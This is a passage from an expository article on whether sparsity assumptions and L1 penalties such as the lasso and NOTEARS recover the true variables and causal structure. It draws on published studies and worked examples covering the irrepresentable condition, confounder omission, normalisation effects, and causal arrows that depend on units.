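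For industrial production, a q of 0.23 corresponds to about 30 of the 130 predictors, but the method could not identify which 30. It excluded none of the 130 systematically, perhaps because many of them carry similar information. When the researchers looked only at models with a very low q, they saw a clearer pattern of included and excluded predictors. An analyst who insists on a small model could therefore mistake a pattern produced by that restriction for evidence that only a few predictors matter.

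Averages over models with at most five or ten predictors also generally forecast held-out data less well than averages over models of every size, except when forecasting murder rates. Choosing a single small model usually made the forecasts even worse.

### How far the result depends on the prior

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, Fava and Lopes (2020) reanalysed five of the six data sets in response to an earlier version of this work. They argue that the normal distribution in the prior favours dense models. Giving a predictor a tiny coefficient fits the data almost exactly as well as leaving it out, so the method has little basis for excluding it, and its probability of inclusion stays high.

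Fava and Lopes added two columns of random numbers to each data set and measured how often the model included them. The rates were 1.6% and 3.9% in the murder data, 56% and 55% in the data on economic growth by country, and 71% and 48% in the data on the returns on US shares over Treasury bills. The exact rates mean little because Fava and Lopes drew only one pair of columns per data set, but the results show that a high probability of inclusion is weak evidence that a predictor matters.

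They then replaced the normal distribution with a Student's t distribution, whose heavier tails make large coefficients more plausible. In the most heavy-tailed version, only 7 of the 130 predictors of industrial production had an inclusion probability above 50%. For court rulings, the number fell from 106 to 30, out of 138.

These results undermine any count of the relevant predictors, including the smaller ones, because the heavier tails are also an assumption. In a simulation with three real predictors out of 16, both priors picked the right ones when noise was low and made mistakes when it was high. Fava and Lopes agree that nobody should assume sparsity in economic data without statistical evidence. Their objection affects the forecasting results less, because changing a near-zero coefficient to exactly zero hardly changes a forecast.

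### Sparse in one coding and dense in another

The number of non-zero coefficients also depends on how the analyst writes down the variables. Suppose that some outcome is the same for everyone under 50 and 2 units higher for everyone older, and that a data set records age by decade, from the twenties to the seventies. Two ways of coding age describe this pattern exactly:

| Coding | Coefficients | Non-zero | Sum of absolute values |
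|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator per decade, compared with the twenties | 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Indicators for "30 or over", "40 or over" and so on | 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |

Ordinary least squares regression, which has no penalty, gives the same predictions under both codings. An L1 penalty is three times as large for the first coding, so a lasso's predictions can differ between the two.

In *The Fragility of Sparsity*, Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2026) measured how much such choices matter in published research. Economists often use a lasso to choose control variables when they estimate the effect of a treatment on an outcome. Of 47 empirical papers that used this or a similar method, 76% did not make clear how the controls were coded.

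One of the three studies that Kolesár and colleagues reanalysed estimates the effect of legalised abortion on later crime, from the same source as the murder data above. Its 303 columns of controls include nine redundant ones, which the analyst has to drop. There are about 3 trillion ways to do so, and none of them affects ordinary least squares. For violent crime, the estimated effects were as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

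| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.006 (0.755) |
| Lasso-based, original coding | −0.160 (0.112) |
| Lasso-based, different redundant columns dropped | −0.216 to −0.109 |
| Lasso-based, controls rescaled before taking powers and products | −0.160 to −0.122 |

The original estimate of −0.160 means that crime falls by about 16% when the abortion measure rises by one unit. Dropping different columns moved the estimate by about one standard error. A wider search, which varied each control's zero point before calculating its powers, gave estimates from −0.239 to 0.107. That range is about three times the original standard error and includes both signs. A study of Black workers' jobs after the Second World War selects controls by statistical significance instead of a lasso. In that study, dropping different redundant columns moved the estimate between 0.242 and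 0.657, a range about two and a half times the original standard error.

Kolesár and colleagues also calculated how rare sparse codings are. If only one of p controls has an effect and the axes are rotated at random, the chance that the new coefficients are even approximately sparse is roughly p^(−p/4), which is below 10⁻²¹ for 50 controls. Researchers don't choose codings at random, but the figure shows how unlikely an arbitrary choice is to be the right one.

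Giannone and colleagues note that for any linear model, one can find a rotation after the fact that makes the model sparse. Asking whether a system is sparse is therefore meaningful only for variables chosen in advance. They chose the original predictors, partly because people are tempted to interpret those economically. The same issue affects learned causal graphs, where the units of measurement matter, and neural networks, where individual neurons are only one possible set of coordinates.

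### Two tests of sparsity

A poor choice of coding might explain the unstable estimates, but there may also be no reasonable coding that is sparse. Kolesár and colleagues developed two tests of sparsity for data sets with fewer controls than observations, where sparse estimates can be compared with ordinary least squares.

The residual test compares how well the two methods fit. Ordinary least squares always leaves smaller errors than the lasso, partly because it uses every control to fit noise. If sparsity holds, that should account for nearly all of its advantage. The test rejects sparsity at the 5% level when

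RSS_lasso − RSS_OLS ≥ Σᵢ eᵢ²Pᵢᵢ + 1.645 √(2 Σ_{i≠j} eᵢ²eⱼ²Pᵢⱼ²).

RSS is the sum of squared errors, eᵢ is the lasso's error for observation i, and P is the matrix that converts observed outcomes into ordinary least squares fitted values. The first term on the right is the expected gain from fitting noise, and the second allows for chance. A larger gap means that the controls the lasso dropped matter collectively. The researchers apply the test separately to the regressions that predict the outcome and the treatment, because the lasso-based method in the crime study needs both to be sparse.

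The other test, a version of one that Hausman proposed in 1978, compares the sparse and ordinary least squares estimates of the treatment's effect. If sparsity holds, both methods estimate the same quantity, but ordinary least squares is noisier. When the noise has equal variance across observations, the variance of the difference between the estimates is the variance of the ordinary estimate minus that of the sparse one. A difference that is too large given that variance is evidence against sparsity. Economists often report a lasso-based estimate to check an ordinary one, but Kolesár and colleagues argue that a disagreement casts doubt on the sparsity assumption instead.

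The three studies cover seven outcomes. With the original codings, at least one test rejected sparsity for every outcome except property crime. For five outcomes, the researchers found no alternative coding that passed every test. Passing would not have proved sparsity, because nobody has worked out how often the tests detect a failure. For violent crime, the Hausman test had little chance of detecting a failure because the ordinary estimate was so imprecise. The rejection there came from the regression that predicts the abortion measure, with a p-value of 0.3%.

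The standard errors for violent crime are another warning sign. With 294 usable controls, 576 observations and equal noise throughout, a correct sparsity assumption could reduce the standard error to √(1 − 294/576), or 70%, of the ordinary one. The lasso-based standard error was 15% of the ordinary one. Unequal noise might explain part of the gap, but the lasso might also have left out controls that mattered.

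Results were mixed for murder rates, the one clearly sparse case in Giannone and colleagues' study. The test did not reject sparsity in the regression that predicts murder (p = 43%), which agrees with their finding. It did reject sparsity in the regression that predicts the abortion measure (p = 0.4%), though not under some alternative codings. A few controls may be enough to predict murder rates but too few to isolate the effect of abortion on them.

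Kolesár and colleagues recommend ordinary least squares unless the number of controls approaches or exceeds the number of observations. Some restriction is then unavoidable, and they ask researchers who choose sparsity to explain why it should hold for their coding of the controls.

### One cause behind many proxies

A model built on measured variables can also be dense when the underlying causes are few. Suppose a single hidden cause drives an outcome, and four measurements with independent errors each have a correlation of 0.5 with that cause. The average of the four has a correlation of 0.76 with the cause, because the errors partly cancel. The best prediction therefore uses all four measurements, and a penalty that keeps only one makes the prediction worse without identifying the cause.

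Dickerson, Julliard and Mueller (2026) find this kind of pattern in finance in *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo*. They considered 54 factors that earlier research had proposed to explain why some shares and corporate bonds earn higher average returns than others. These factors can form about 18 quadrillion models. With a spike-and-slab prior that favoured no particular model size, the median number of factors was 22, with a 95% range of 15 to 29. Models with fewer than ten factors had almost zero probability.

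Those counts should be treated with the same caution as the earlier ones. In Dickerson and colleagues' own simulations, a useless factor's probability of inclusion returns to its prior value of 50%, which inflates the count. Their tests of pricing, which measure how well a model explains average returns, are better evidence. An average over all the models explained returns better than every small model they tried, including on assets they had not used to fit it. When they changed the prior to impose sparsity, pricing got worse but was still better than the competing models'.

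Five factors stood out as likely sources of risk in their own right, but leaving out the most likely factors made the full average only slightly worse. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that many factors are noisy proxies for the same hidden risks. A factor can therefore improve the predictions without being a distinct cause, and removing a factor that is a distinct cause can leave the predictions almost as good.

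### When a penalty helps without sparsity

An L1 penalty making an estimate more accurate does not show that the true dependencies are few. Simulations in *SPIDER* (Zhang and Takahashi, 2026) show why. The paper's method estimates directed information flow between brain regions, meaning how much one region's past activity helps predict another's activity once the past activity of all the other regions is known. It combines recordings that each cover only some of the regions, and it applies an L1 penalty to the inverse of a matrix describing how the signals vary together at each frequency.

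One study simulated networks of 50 variables in which 5%, 50%, 75% or 95% of the possible connections were absent, and compared estimates made with and without a small penalty. When connections were sparse, the penalty brought the estimates closer to the true information flow. The benefit shrank as the networks became denser, and in very dense ones the penalty could increase the error.

Zhang and Takahashi also compared the estimates with one calculated from a simultaneous recording of all 50 variables. The penalty brought the estimates closer to that one at every level of sparsity, including in the dense networks. They attribute this to lower variance, saying that the penalty dampens random errors from combining partial recordings and filling in missing pairs.

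With real brains, only the second kind of comparison is possible. In recordings of 59 neurons from a mouse's visual cortex, a moderate penalty brought the combined estimate closer to the one from the full recording, while a strong penalty made it worse. The moderate penalty reduced the error for pairs of neurons that had been recorded together but increased it for the other pairs, probably because it shrank connections that were already weak. The experiment supports using a moderate penalty with this method, but it doesn't show that the connections between these neurons are sparse, because the penalty also helped in dense simulated networks.

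## When an L1 penalty keeps the right variables

The second premise is that when only a few variables matter, the L1 penalty selects those variables. Linear regression is the best place to test this, because statisticians have worked out when the lasso selects the right ones.

### The irrepresentable condition

Call a variable relevant if its true coefficient is not zero. In *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, Zhao and Yu (2006) proved that the lasso's success depends mainly on how the irrelevant variables correlate with the relevant ones. Their irrepresentable condition requires

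|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1

for every irrelevant variable. C₁₁ contains the covariances among the relevant variables, C₂₁ contains the covariances between irrelevant and relevant variables, and sign(β₁) lists the direction of each true effect as +1 or −1.

The condition for one irrelevant variable depends on the coefficients from regressing it on the relevant ones. After reversing the sign of any coefficient whose variable lowers the outcome, the sum of the coefficients must lie between −1 and 1.

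If the absolute total stays below 1 by some fixed margin η, and λ changes with the sample size at a suitable rate, the probability that the lasso selects exactly the relevant variables approaches 1 as the sample grows. If the total is 1 or more, the probability of getting both the variables and their signs right does not approach 1, even if an analyst could pick the best λ for each data set with hindsight.

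With limited data, the true effects must also be large enough. Zhao and Yu's proof requires, roughly, that each relevant coefficient satisfy

|βⱼ| > λ |(C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁))ⱼ| + sampling error,

where the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n observations. When the relevant variables are uncorrelated and standardised, the first term is just λ, as in soft-thresholding. A tiny λ doesn't solve the problem, because λη has to exceed the chance covariances between the irrelevant variables and the noise. If the condition's value is 0.9, then η is 0.1 and λ must be ten times as large as those covariances. Real effects smaller than that disappear.

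### A non-cause that survives alone

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent with variance 1, and let Y = X₁ + X₂. Let X₃ = 0.6X₁ + 0.6X₂ + e, where e is independent noise with variance 0.28. X₃ also has variance 1, and it does not affect Y. Its coefficients on the two causes add up to 1.2, so the condition fails.

With unlimited data, the lasso minimises half the expected squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃. A change of variables makes this easy to solve. Write b₃ = t, b₁ = a₁ − 0.6t and b₂ = a₂ − 0.6t, so that the prediction becomes a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + te. As long as no coefficient is negative, the objective is

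½(1 − a₁)² + ½(1 − a₂)² + 0.14t² + λ(a₁ + a₂ − 0.2t).

The minimum is at a₁ = a₂ = 1 − λ and t = 0.2λ/0.28 = 0.714λ, so each of the two causes has a coefficient of 1 − 1.43λ, and X₃ has a coefficient of 0.714λ.

The failure comes from the term −0.2t. One unit of X₃ can replace 0.6 units each of X₁ and X₂, which lowers the sum of the coefficients by 0.2. The replacement also adds the noise e to the prediction, but the squared error from that noise grows with t², so a small enough positive t always lowers the sum of the error and the penalty.

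At λ = 0.7 the coefficients on both causes reach zero. Between λ = 0.7 and λ = 1.2, only X₃ has a nonzero coefficient, which equals 1.2 − λ.

| λ | X₁ (cause) | X₂ (cause) | X₃ (not a cause) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No positive λ gives nonzero coefficients to X₁ and X₂ alone, and the sparsest explanation contains only X₃, which is not a cause. More data would not help, because the calculation already uses the true covariances. X₃ appears only because of the penalty, since regression without it gives X₃ a coefficient of exactly zero.

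The signs of the effects matter too. Zhao and Yu simulated 1,000 observations of a similar system, in which X₃ had coefficients of ⅔ on each of two relevant variables. When the true effects were 2 and 3, the condition's value was 1.33, and X₃ entered the model first and stayed in. When they were −2 and 3, the two coefficients cancelled, the value was 0, and a suitable λ removed X₃.

### How often the condition holds

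An analyst can't check the condition directly, because it depends on which variables are relevant, but some patterns of correlation guarantee it. It holds when all the variables are uncorrelated, or when only one is relevant and none of the others duplicates it. With q relevant variables, it holds if every pairwise correlation is safely below 1/(2q − 1) in size. That limit is 0.33 for two relevant variables, 0.11 for five and 0.05 for ten, so it soon becomes too strict for most observational data.

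To see how demanding the condition is without such guarantees, Zhao and Yu drew 1,000 random covariance matrices for each of several problem sizes. These are the shares that met it:

| Share of variables that are relevant | 8 variables | 32 variables | 256 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in eight | 100% | 83.1% | 19.5% |
| One in four | 72.7% | 22.3% | 0% |
| One in two | 33.8% | 1.3% | 0% |

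The percentages show how quickly the condition becomes hard to meet as the number of relevant variables grows. They can't be used to estimate how often the lasso fails in a particular field, such as genetics, because random matrices don't represent any particular field.

Zhao and Yu also checked that the condition predicts whether the lasso finds the right model. They generated 100 random designs with 32 variables, five of them relevant, and ran the lasso 1,000 times on each. When the condition's value was below about 0.8, some λ almost always gave the right model. When it was above about 1.3, almost no run gave the right model at any λ.

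### False discoveries among independent variables

The lasso makes mistakes even when the variables are independent, though correlation is the usual explanation for them. In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent variables. Two hundred of the variables had an effect of 4, and the noise had a variance of 1. These effects are strong enough that ranking the variables by their ordinary least squares estimates almost certainly puts all 200 relevant ones on top.

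The lasso path is the series of lasso solutions as λ falls from a value at which every coefficient is zero. In 100 simulations, the first irrelevant variable entered the path when the lasso had selected an average of only 32 of the 200 relevant ones. Once it had selected all 200, an average of 15% of the selected variables were irrelevant.

Su and colleagues attribute these errors to shrinkage. The lasso underestimates the coefficients it keeps, so part of each real effect remains in the residuals. With many relevant variables, these leftovers together act like extra noise, and some irrelevant variables happen to correlate with it.

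The irrepresentable condition shows the same problem. The variables are independent in the population but slightly correlated in a finite sample, and the condition adds up 200 of these small correlations for each irrelevant variable. At this sample size, the condition's value, before taking the absolute value, is roughly normal across the irrelevant variables, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(200/809), or about 0.5. About 35 of the 800 irrelevant variables (4%) should therefore violate the condition. In the simulations, between 22 and 54 irrelevant variables entered before the last relevant one.

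Su and colleagues also proved that, for independent, normally distributed variables, no choice of λ can keep both false discoveries and missed variables low when the number of variables and the number of observations grow together and the share of relevant variables stays fixed. This holds even if λ is chosen after looking at the data, and even if there is no noise. The result doesn't contradict Zhao and Yu, whose guarantees require the number of relevant variables to grow more slowly than the number of observations.

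The lasso does better when fewer variables are relevant, but it can still select irrelevant ones. One test used 250 observations and 1,000 variables, of which only 18 were relevant. Each of the 18 had an effect about nine times the standard deviation of the noise. When the lasso had found all 18, 13.4% of the variables it had selected were irrelevant. Without noise, the figure was 1.7%, and the lasso separated relevant from irrelevant variables perfectly in 75% of runs.

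### Different samples, different variables

With real data nobody knows the true support, but an analyst can check whether the selected variables change from one sample to another. In *Machine Learning*, Mullainathan and Spiess (2017) used 150 variables to predict the value of American homes. On held-out homes, the lasso explained 43.3% of the variance in log value, and ordinary least squares explained 41.7%.

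Mullainathan and Spiess then divided all 51,808 homes at random into ten groups and fitted a lasso to each. Every fit left out more than half of the variables, but the selected variables differed so much between groups that few stable patterns remained. The share of variance explained was about the same in all ten groups. They explain in an online appendix that they used the same λ throughout so that differences in tuning could not cause the instability.

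They explain that many of the variables are substitutes. A home's number of rooms and its floor area carry similar information, so chance differences between samples determine which one the lasso keeps. Ordinary least squares would show this ambiguity as large standard errors on both coefficients. The lasso sets one of the coefficients to zero, and if it zeroes the one for floor area, a reader could easily conclude that floor area doesn't matter.

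An L1 penalty can consistently select the wrong variables. In the three-variable example with λ = 1, it selects X₃ alone in every large sample. Stability selection counts how often a variable is selected in random subsamples, so it would keep X₃ at that λ. Knockoffs use a different test, which compares the variables with added decoys.

### Confounders that predict the outcome weakly

A lasso that chooses controls only by how well they predict the outcome can drop a control needed to estimate a treatment's effect. *Double Lasso Variable Selection*, a guide for researchers, warns that this can happen with variables that predict the treatment strongly but the outcome only modestly.

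Suppose that a drug has no effect on recovery time, but sicker patients get higher doses. Let severity S have variance 1, let the dose be D = S + v, where v is independent of S and has variance 0.25, and let recovery time be 0.2S plus independent noise. A lasso that predicts recovery time from dose and severity, with a penalty only on severity, can drop severity because dose carries most of the same information. After the model accounts for dose, severity's remaining covariance with recovery time is 0.04, so any λ above 0.04 removes severity. Dose then gets a coefficient of 0.2/1.25 = 0.16, and the drug appears to slow recovery.

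Post-double selection, which Belloni and colleagues introduced in 2014, adds a second search for controls:

1. Use a lasso to predict the outcome from the controls, without the treatment.
2. Use another lasso to predict the treatment from the controls.
3. Run ordinary least squares of the outcome on the treatment and every control that either lasso kept.

With λ = 0.25, the first lasso drops severity because its covariance with recovery is only 0.2. The second keeps it because its covariance with dose is 1. The final regression therefore includes severity and correctly estimates an effect of zero.

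The method still fails when both lassos miss the same confounder. Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods*, show that this can happen often, even when very few controls matter. In their basic simulation there were 500 observations and 200 controls. Five of the controls affected both the treatment and the outcome, with coefficients of 1, and the treatment had no effect. Only the standard deviation of the controls varied:

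| Standard deviation of each control | What the two lassos selected | Bias in the treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Almost always none of the five | Small |
| 0.15 | Almost always none of the five | Large |
| 0.3 | Some of the five | Present, with more variable estimates |
| 0.5 | Almost always all five | Close to zero |

The risk of bias from omitted confounders is greatest when they vary moderately. Confounders that barely vary do little harm when the lasso omits them, and those that vary a lot are easy to detect. At a standard deviation of 0.15, omitting all five confounders produces a bias of about 0.10, more than twice the standard error. A confidence interval that ignores this bias will often exclude the true effect of zero.

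More data makes the problem less common but does not remove it. With 10,000 observations, 4,000 controls and five confounders, both lassos still missed all five confounders when the confounders' standard deviation was 0.05. The bias was again large relative to the spread of the estimates.

The choice of λ also matters, and Wüthrich and Zhu found no simple rule for it. With 200 observations, a standard recommendation gave biases of up to twice the standard deviation of the estimates. Raising λ by 50% increased the maximum bias to more than four times the standard deviation. Choosing λ by prediction error on held-out data worked well when the treatment had no effect but could do badly when it had one.

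Wüthrich and Zhu used data on 9,915 American households to estimate how eligibility for a 401(k) retirement plan affects wealth. With 167 controls, post-double selection gave an effect of $6,624, close to the $6,752 from ordinary least squares with every control. Without controls, the estimate was $35,670, so the controls clearly matter. In random subsamples of 400 to 1,600 households, post-double selection could be far from its own full-sample estimate on average, by an amount that depended heavily on λ.

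They suggest checking whether the estimate changes when λ increases, and adding controls that are important according to theory or earlier knowledge. When there are fewer controls than observations, they consider ordinary least squares a good alternative if the standard errors account for the large number of controls. It avoided the bias in their simulations, but its confidence intervals were somewhat wider.

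### How normalisation changes the survivors

Different ways of putting variables on a common scale can make an L1 penalty select different variables. In *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, Larsson and Wallin (2025) compared two common methods on four real data sets, choosing λ by prediction error each time. Standardisation divides each variable by its standard deviation, and the other method divides it by its largest absolute value. In the triazines data set, the five variables with the largest coefficients under standardisation all had zero coefficients under the other method.

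Much of their analysis concerns binary variables, which take only the values 0 and 1. If a share q of the values are 1, the variance is v = q(1 − q). For uncorrelated variables and no noise, dividing the variable by a scale s before fitting the lasso shrinks its coefficient, in the original units, by λs/v. (Here λ applies to half the average squared error, as in the three-variable example.)

Take two binary variables that each raise the outcome by 1. Half of the people have the first characteristic, and 1% have the second. With λ = 0.1, the lasso gives these coefficients:

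| Scale s | Common characteristic (50%) | Rare characteristic (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value | 0.6 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.8 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.9 | 0.9 |

After the usual standardisation, the lasso drops the rare characteristic, although it has the same effect as the common one on anyone who has it. Dividing by the variance instead treats the two equally, but it makes the estimates for rare characteristics noisier. With this scaling, as a characteristic becomes very rare, the probability that the lasso selects it approaches 1 even if it has no effect.

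Normalising data that mix binary and continuous variables also means choosing how large a change in a continuous variable, such as income, counts as equivalent to having a binary characteristic. Larsson and Wallin use two standard deviations but say that the choice should reflect knowledge of the data where possible. Every normalisation involves such a choice, even if the analyst doesn't notice it. The recoding of controls that changed the abortion estimates is a related problem.

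Changing units can correct the result in the three-variable example. If someone records X₃ in units twice as large, its values halve, the condition's value falls from 1.2 to 0.6, and a small λ gives the right support. Standardising X₃ would reverse this. But only someone who already suspected that X₃ didn't belong in the support would have reason to choose those units.

### Remedies

The adaptive lasso is designed to make that choice from the data. It replaces the penalty on each coefficient with λ|bⱼ|/|b̂ⱼ|, where b̂ⱼ is a first estimate, usually from ordinary least squares. In the three-variable example, the first estimates approach 1, 1 and 0 as the sample grows. The penalty on X₃ becomes so heavy that X₃ drops out, while both causes stay. Larsson and Wallin classify it as a form of normalisation, since it amounts to rescaling each variable according to its first estimate.

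The adaptive lasso's weakness is that it depends on those first estimates. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution when the variables outnumber the observations, so analysts typically start from ridge regression, which spreads weight across correlated variables. In the example, a ridge penalty of strength 1 gives first estimates of 0.39, 0.39 and 0.37. With these estimates, the condition's value falls only from 1.2 to about 1.1, so the adaptive lasso still can't isolate the two causes.

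Non-convex penalties such as SCAD and MC+ shrink small coefficients as the L1 penalty does, but they shrink larger ones less and eventually not at all. Zhao and Yu argue that the lasso selects irrelevant variables to compensate for shrinking the relevant ones too much, so a remedy should behave more like an L0 penalty. Su and colleagues proved that an L0 penalty can separate relevant from irrelevant variables almost perfectly when the variables are independent and the effects are very strong, and they expect the same of well-tuned SCAD and MC+.

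The drawback is that the objective can have several local minima. This happens with MC+ in the three-variable example when λ = 0.4 and the shrinkage fades to zero at a coefficient of 0.8. The correct model, with coefficients of 1, 1 and 0, has an objective value of 0.32. A model with X₃ alone and a coefficient of 1.2 has a higher value, 0.44, but any small change to it raises the value further. An algorithm that starts from zero and adjusts the strongest predictor first will stop at this model.

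Even an exact search with an L0 penalty can select the wrong variable if the penalty is too strong. X₃ alone explains 72% of the variance in Y, while the two causes, X₁ and X₂, each explain 50% alone. An L0 penalty below 0.28 per variable selects both causes, but a penalty between 0.28 and 0.72 selects only X₃. If the explanation is limited to one variable, any method that ranks variables by how well they predict Y will select X₃, which is not a cause.

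The simplest remedy is to refit the surviving variables without the penalty. This undoes the shrinkage but can't bring back a variable that the lasso dropped. If λ was below 0.7 in the example, all three variables survive, and a refit on enough data correctly gives X₃ a coefficient near zero. If λ was higher, the refit raises X₃'s coefficient to 1.2 and makes the wrong answer look stronger. The usual standard errors from a refit are also misleading, because they don't account for the same data having been used to select the variables.

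When there are many more observations than variables, an analyst may not need the lasso. Zhao and Yu compared it with removing small ordinary least squares coefficients. With large samples, the lasso selected variables no better than this simpler method, even when the irrepresentable condition held, though it seemed to have an advantage with small samples.

All of these remedies assume that the relevant variables are in the data set. Suppose that nobody measured X₁. Ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, then gives X₂ a coefficient of 0.44 and X₃ a coefficient of 0.94 with unlimited data, because X₃ carries information about the missing cause. X₃ gets the larger coefficient even though it has no effect on Y.

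## Learning causal graphs with an L1 penalty

A lasso selects predictors for a chosen outcome, but a method that learns a causal matrix has no designated outcome, so it must determine both which variables to connect and which way each arrow points. An L1 penalty can help identify the connections when few are real, but something else must determine their directions. In the best-known method, the variables' units of measurement can determine them.

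### How NOTEARS works

NOTEARS, a method by Zheng and colleagues, fits a linear causal matrix W by minimising squared error plus an L1 penalty. It requires the graph to be acyclic, meaning that its arrows form no loops. Earlier methods searched through acyclic graphs, often one edge at a time, but there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ such graphs for just ten variables.

NOTEARS replaces this search with a smooth function that measures loops:

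h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d.

Here d is the number of variables, W∘W is the matrix W with every entry squared, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. The exponential of a matrix A is the sum I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …. For A = W∘W, the diagonal of the kth power adds up the weights of all routes that return to their start after k arrows. An acyclic graph has no such routes, so only the first term contributes and h is zero. Squaring the entries prevents positive and negative loops from cancelling. If two variables are joined by an arrow of weight 1 in one direction and weight b in the other, h is about 1.09 when b = 1, about 0.01 when b = 0.1, and zero when b = 0. An optimiser can therefore follow the gradient of h towards an acyclic graph.

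The algorithm, an augmented Lagrangian method with a final threshold, has three steps:

1. Find the W that minimises the objective plus αh(W) + ½ρh(W)², where α and ρ set the cost of loops.
2. Add ρh(W) to α, increase ρ if h is not falling fast enough, and repeat the first step until h is nearly zero. This usually takes fewer than ten rounds.
3. Set every weight smaller than 0.3 in absolute value to zero.

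The threshold removes tiny weights that create cycles, along with many false edges, so a zero in the final matrix can come from the threshold instead of the penalty. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, every true edge had a weight between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, so a threshold of 0.3 was unlikely to delete a well-estimated edge. Real systems may not have such a gap between true effects and zero.

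For the version of NOTEARS with an L1 penalty, Zheng and colleagues adjusted λ until the final graph had as many edges as the one from a competing method, fast greedy search (FGS), or as close as possible. This makes the comparison between the methods fairer, but the number of edges in these NOTEARS graphs is weak evidence of how many dependencies NOTEARS would find on its own. The penalty helped most with only 20 observations. With 1,000, NOTEARS recovered the simulated graphs well without it.

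Because the problem can have several local minima, Zheng and colleagues also compared NOTEARS with an exact search on graphs of ten variables. In one test, with 1,000 observations, about 20 true edges and λ = 0.5, the lowest possible value of the objective was 13.32. NOTEARS reached 13.46 before thresholding, while the true weights gave 15.93. NOTEARS had come close to the minimum, but the true matrix was not the one that minimised the objective. The distance between the minimising matrix and the true one was 2.95, against 0.40 without a penalty. Shrinkage accounts for some of this distance, so the distance doesn't show how many edges were wrong.

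If the causal order is known, the problem splits into a separate lasso for each variable, with the earlier variables as candidate causes. Each lasso still selects the true causes reliably only if the irrepresentable condition holds. An unknown order adds another problem, because different graphs can then fit the data equally well.

### When the sparsest graph is right

In the chain A → B → C, A and C are correlated, but conditioning on B makes them independent. The same is true of the reversed chain A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C. Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent, and independence tests can't distinguish between them. They can distinguish the collider A → B ← C from these three graphs, because its A and C are independent but become dependent after conditioning on B.

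When the relationships are linear and the noise is Gaussian with unknown variances, the ambiguity is even greater. An analyst can put the variables in any order, regress each one on all the earlier ones, and get a graph that reproduces the distribution exactly. With p variables there are up to p! such graphs, one for each possible order. Many of the wrong orders need extra edges, which is a reason to prefer the sparsest graph.

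*Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (Deng, Bello and colleagues, 2024) gives two assumptions that justify this preference. The causal faithfulness assumption is that every independence in the data follows from the true graph, and none from effects that cancel. The sparsest Markov representation assumption, from Raskutti and Uhler (2018), is weaker. It states that, among all graphs whose implied independences hold in the data, the true graph has fewer edges than any outside its own equivalence class.

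Under either assumption, the sparsest graph that fits is correct up to Markov equivalence. It connects the right variables, and any arrow that points the same way in every equivalent graph is correct. The other arrows may point the wrong way. This result links sparsity to causation, but sparsity here means the number of edges (the L0 count), and the result requires data on every common cause.

### When two effects cancel

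Let X, M and N be independent with variance 1, and let

Z = X + M,

Y = X − Z + N.

The true graph has three arrows: X → Z, X → Y and Z → Y. Raising X by one unit raises Y by 1 directly and lowers it by 1 through Z, so the total effect is zero. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = N − M, which shows that X and Y are independent.

The collider X → Z ← Y also implies that X and Y are independent, and it needs only two arrows. With weights of 1 on X and −0.5 on Y, it reproduces all the variances and covariances exactly. A search for the sparsest graph will therefore choose it, however much data there are. But this graph wrongly implies that raising Y by one unit would lower Z by half a unit, and that changing Z would not affect Y.

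Control systems are designed for exact cancellation, though in some other systems it may be a rare coincidence. A good thermostat keeps indoor temperature nearly independent of the weather by adjusting the heating to offset the weather's direct effect.

In this example, the NOTEARS objective does better than counting edges, provided that λ is small. With unlimited data, its minimum has these weights before thresholding:

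| λ | X → Z | X → Y | Z → Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

At λ = 0.25, the learned graph still has all three correct arrows, but the threshold of 0.3 then deletes X → Y. The remaining chain, X → Z → Y, implies that raising X by one unit lowers Y by 0.375, although the true effect is zero. At λ = ⅓ and above, the penalty alone removes X → Y, and the collider has the same objective value as the chain.

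The success at small λ depends on the noise terms X, M and N having equal variances. When they do, squared error can distinguish between graphs that fit the distribution equally well, but a change of units makes the variances unequal.

### Arrows that depend on units

Suppose that X has variance 1 and Y = X + e, where e is independent noise with variance 1. Squared error compares the two possible arrows by adding the variance of the cause to the variance left over in the effect:

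| Units | X → Y (true) | Y → X |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Y in units twice as large | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Both variables standardised | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

In the original units, the true arrow has the lower total. Recording Y in units twice as large halves its values and gives the reversed arrow the lower total, although the system is unchanged. If both variables have variance 1, the two arrows have equal totals.

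In each row, the product of the two residual variances is the same for both arrows, for example 1 × 1 and 2 × 0.5 in the first row. When two pairs of positive numbers have the same product, the pair whose members are closer together has the smaller sum. Squared error therefore favours the arrow that makes the residual variances closer to equal.

The L1 penalty doesn't stop NOTEARS from choosing an arrow's direction by variance. Adding an arrow between two variables lowers the objective by (|c| − λ)²/(2v), where c is their covariance, λ is the penalty weight, and v is the variance of the supposed cause. This reduction is larger when v is smaller, so NOTEARS always makes the variable with the smaller variance the cause, unless λ is large enough to remove the arrow.

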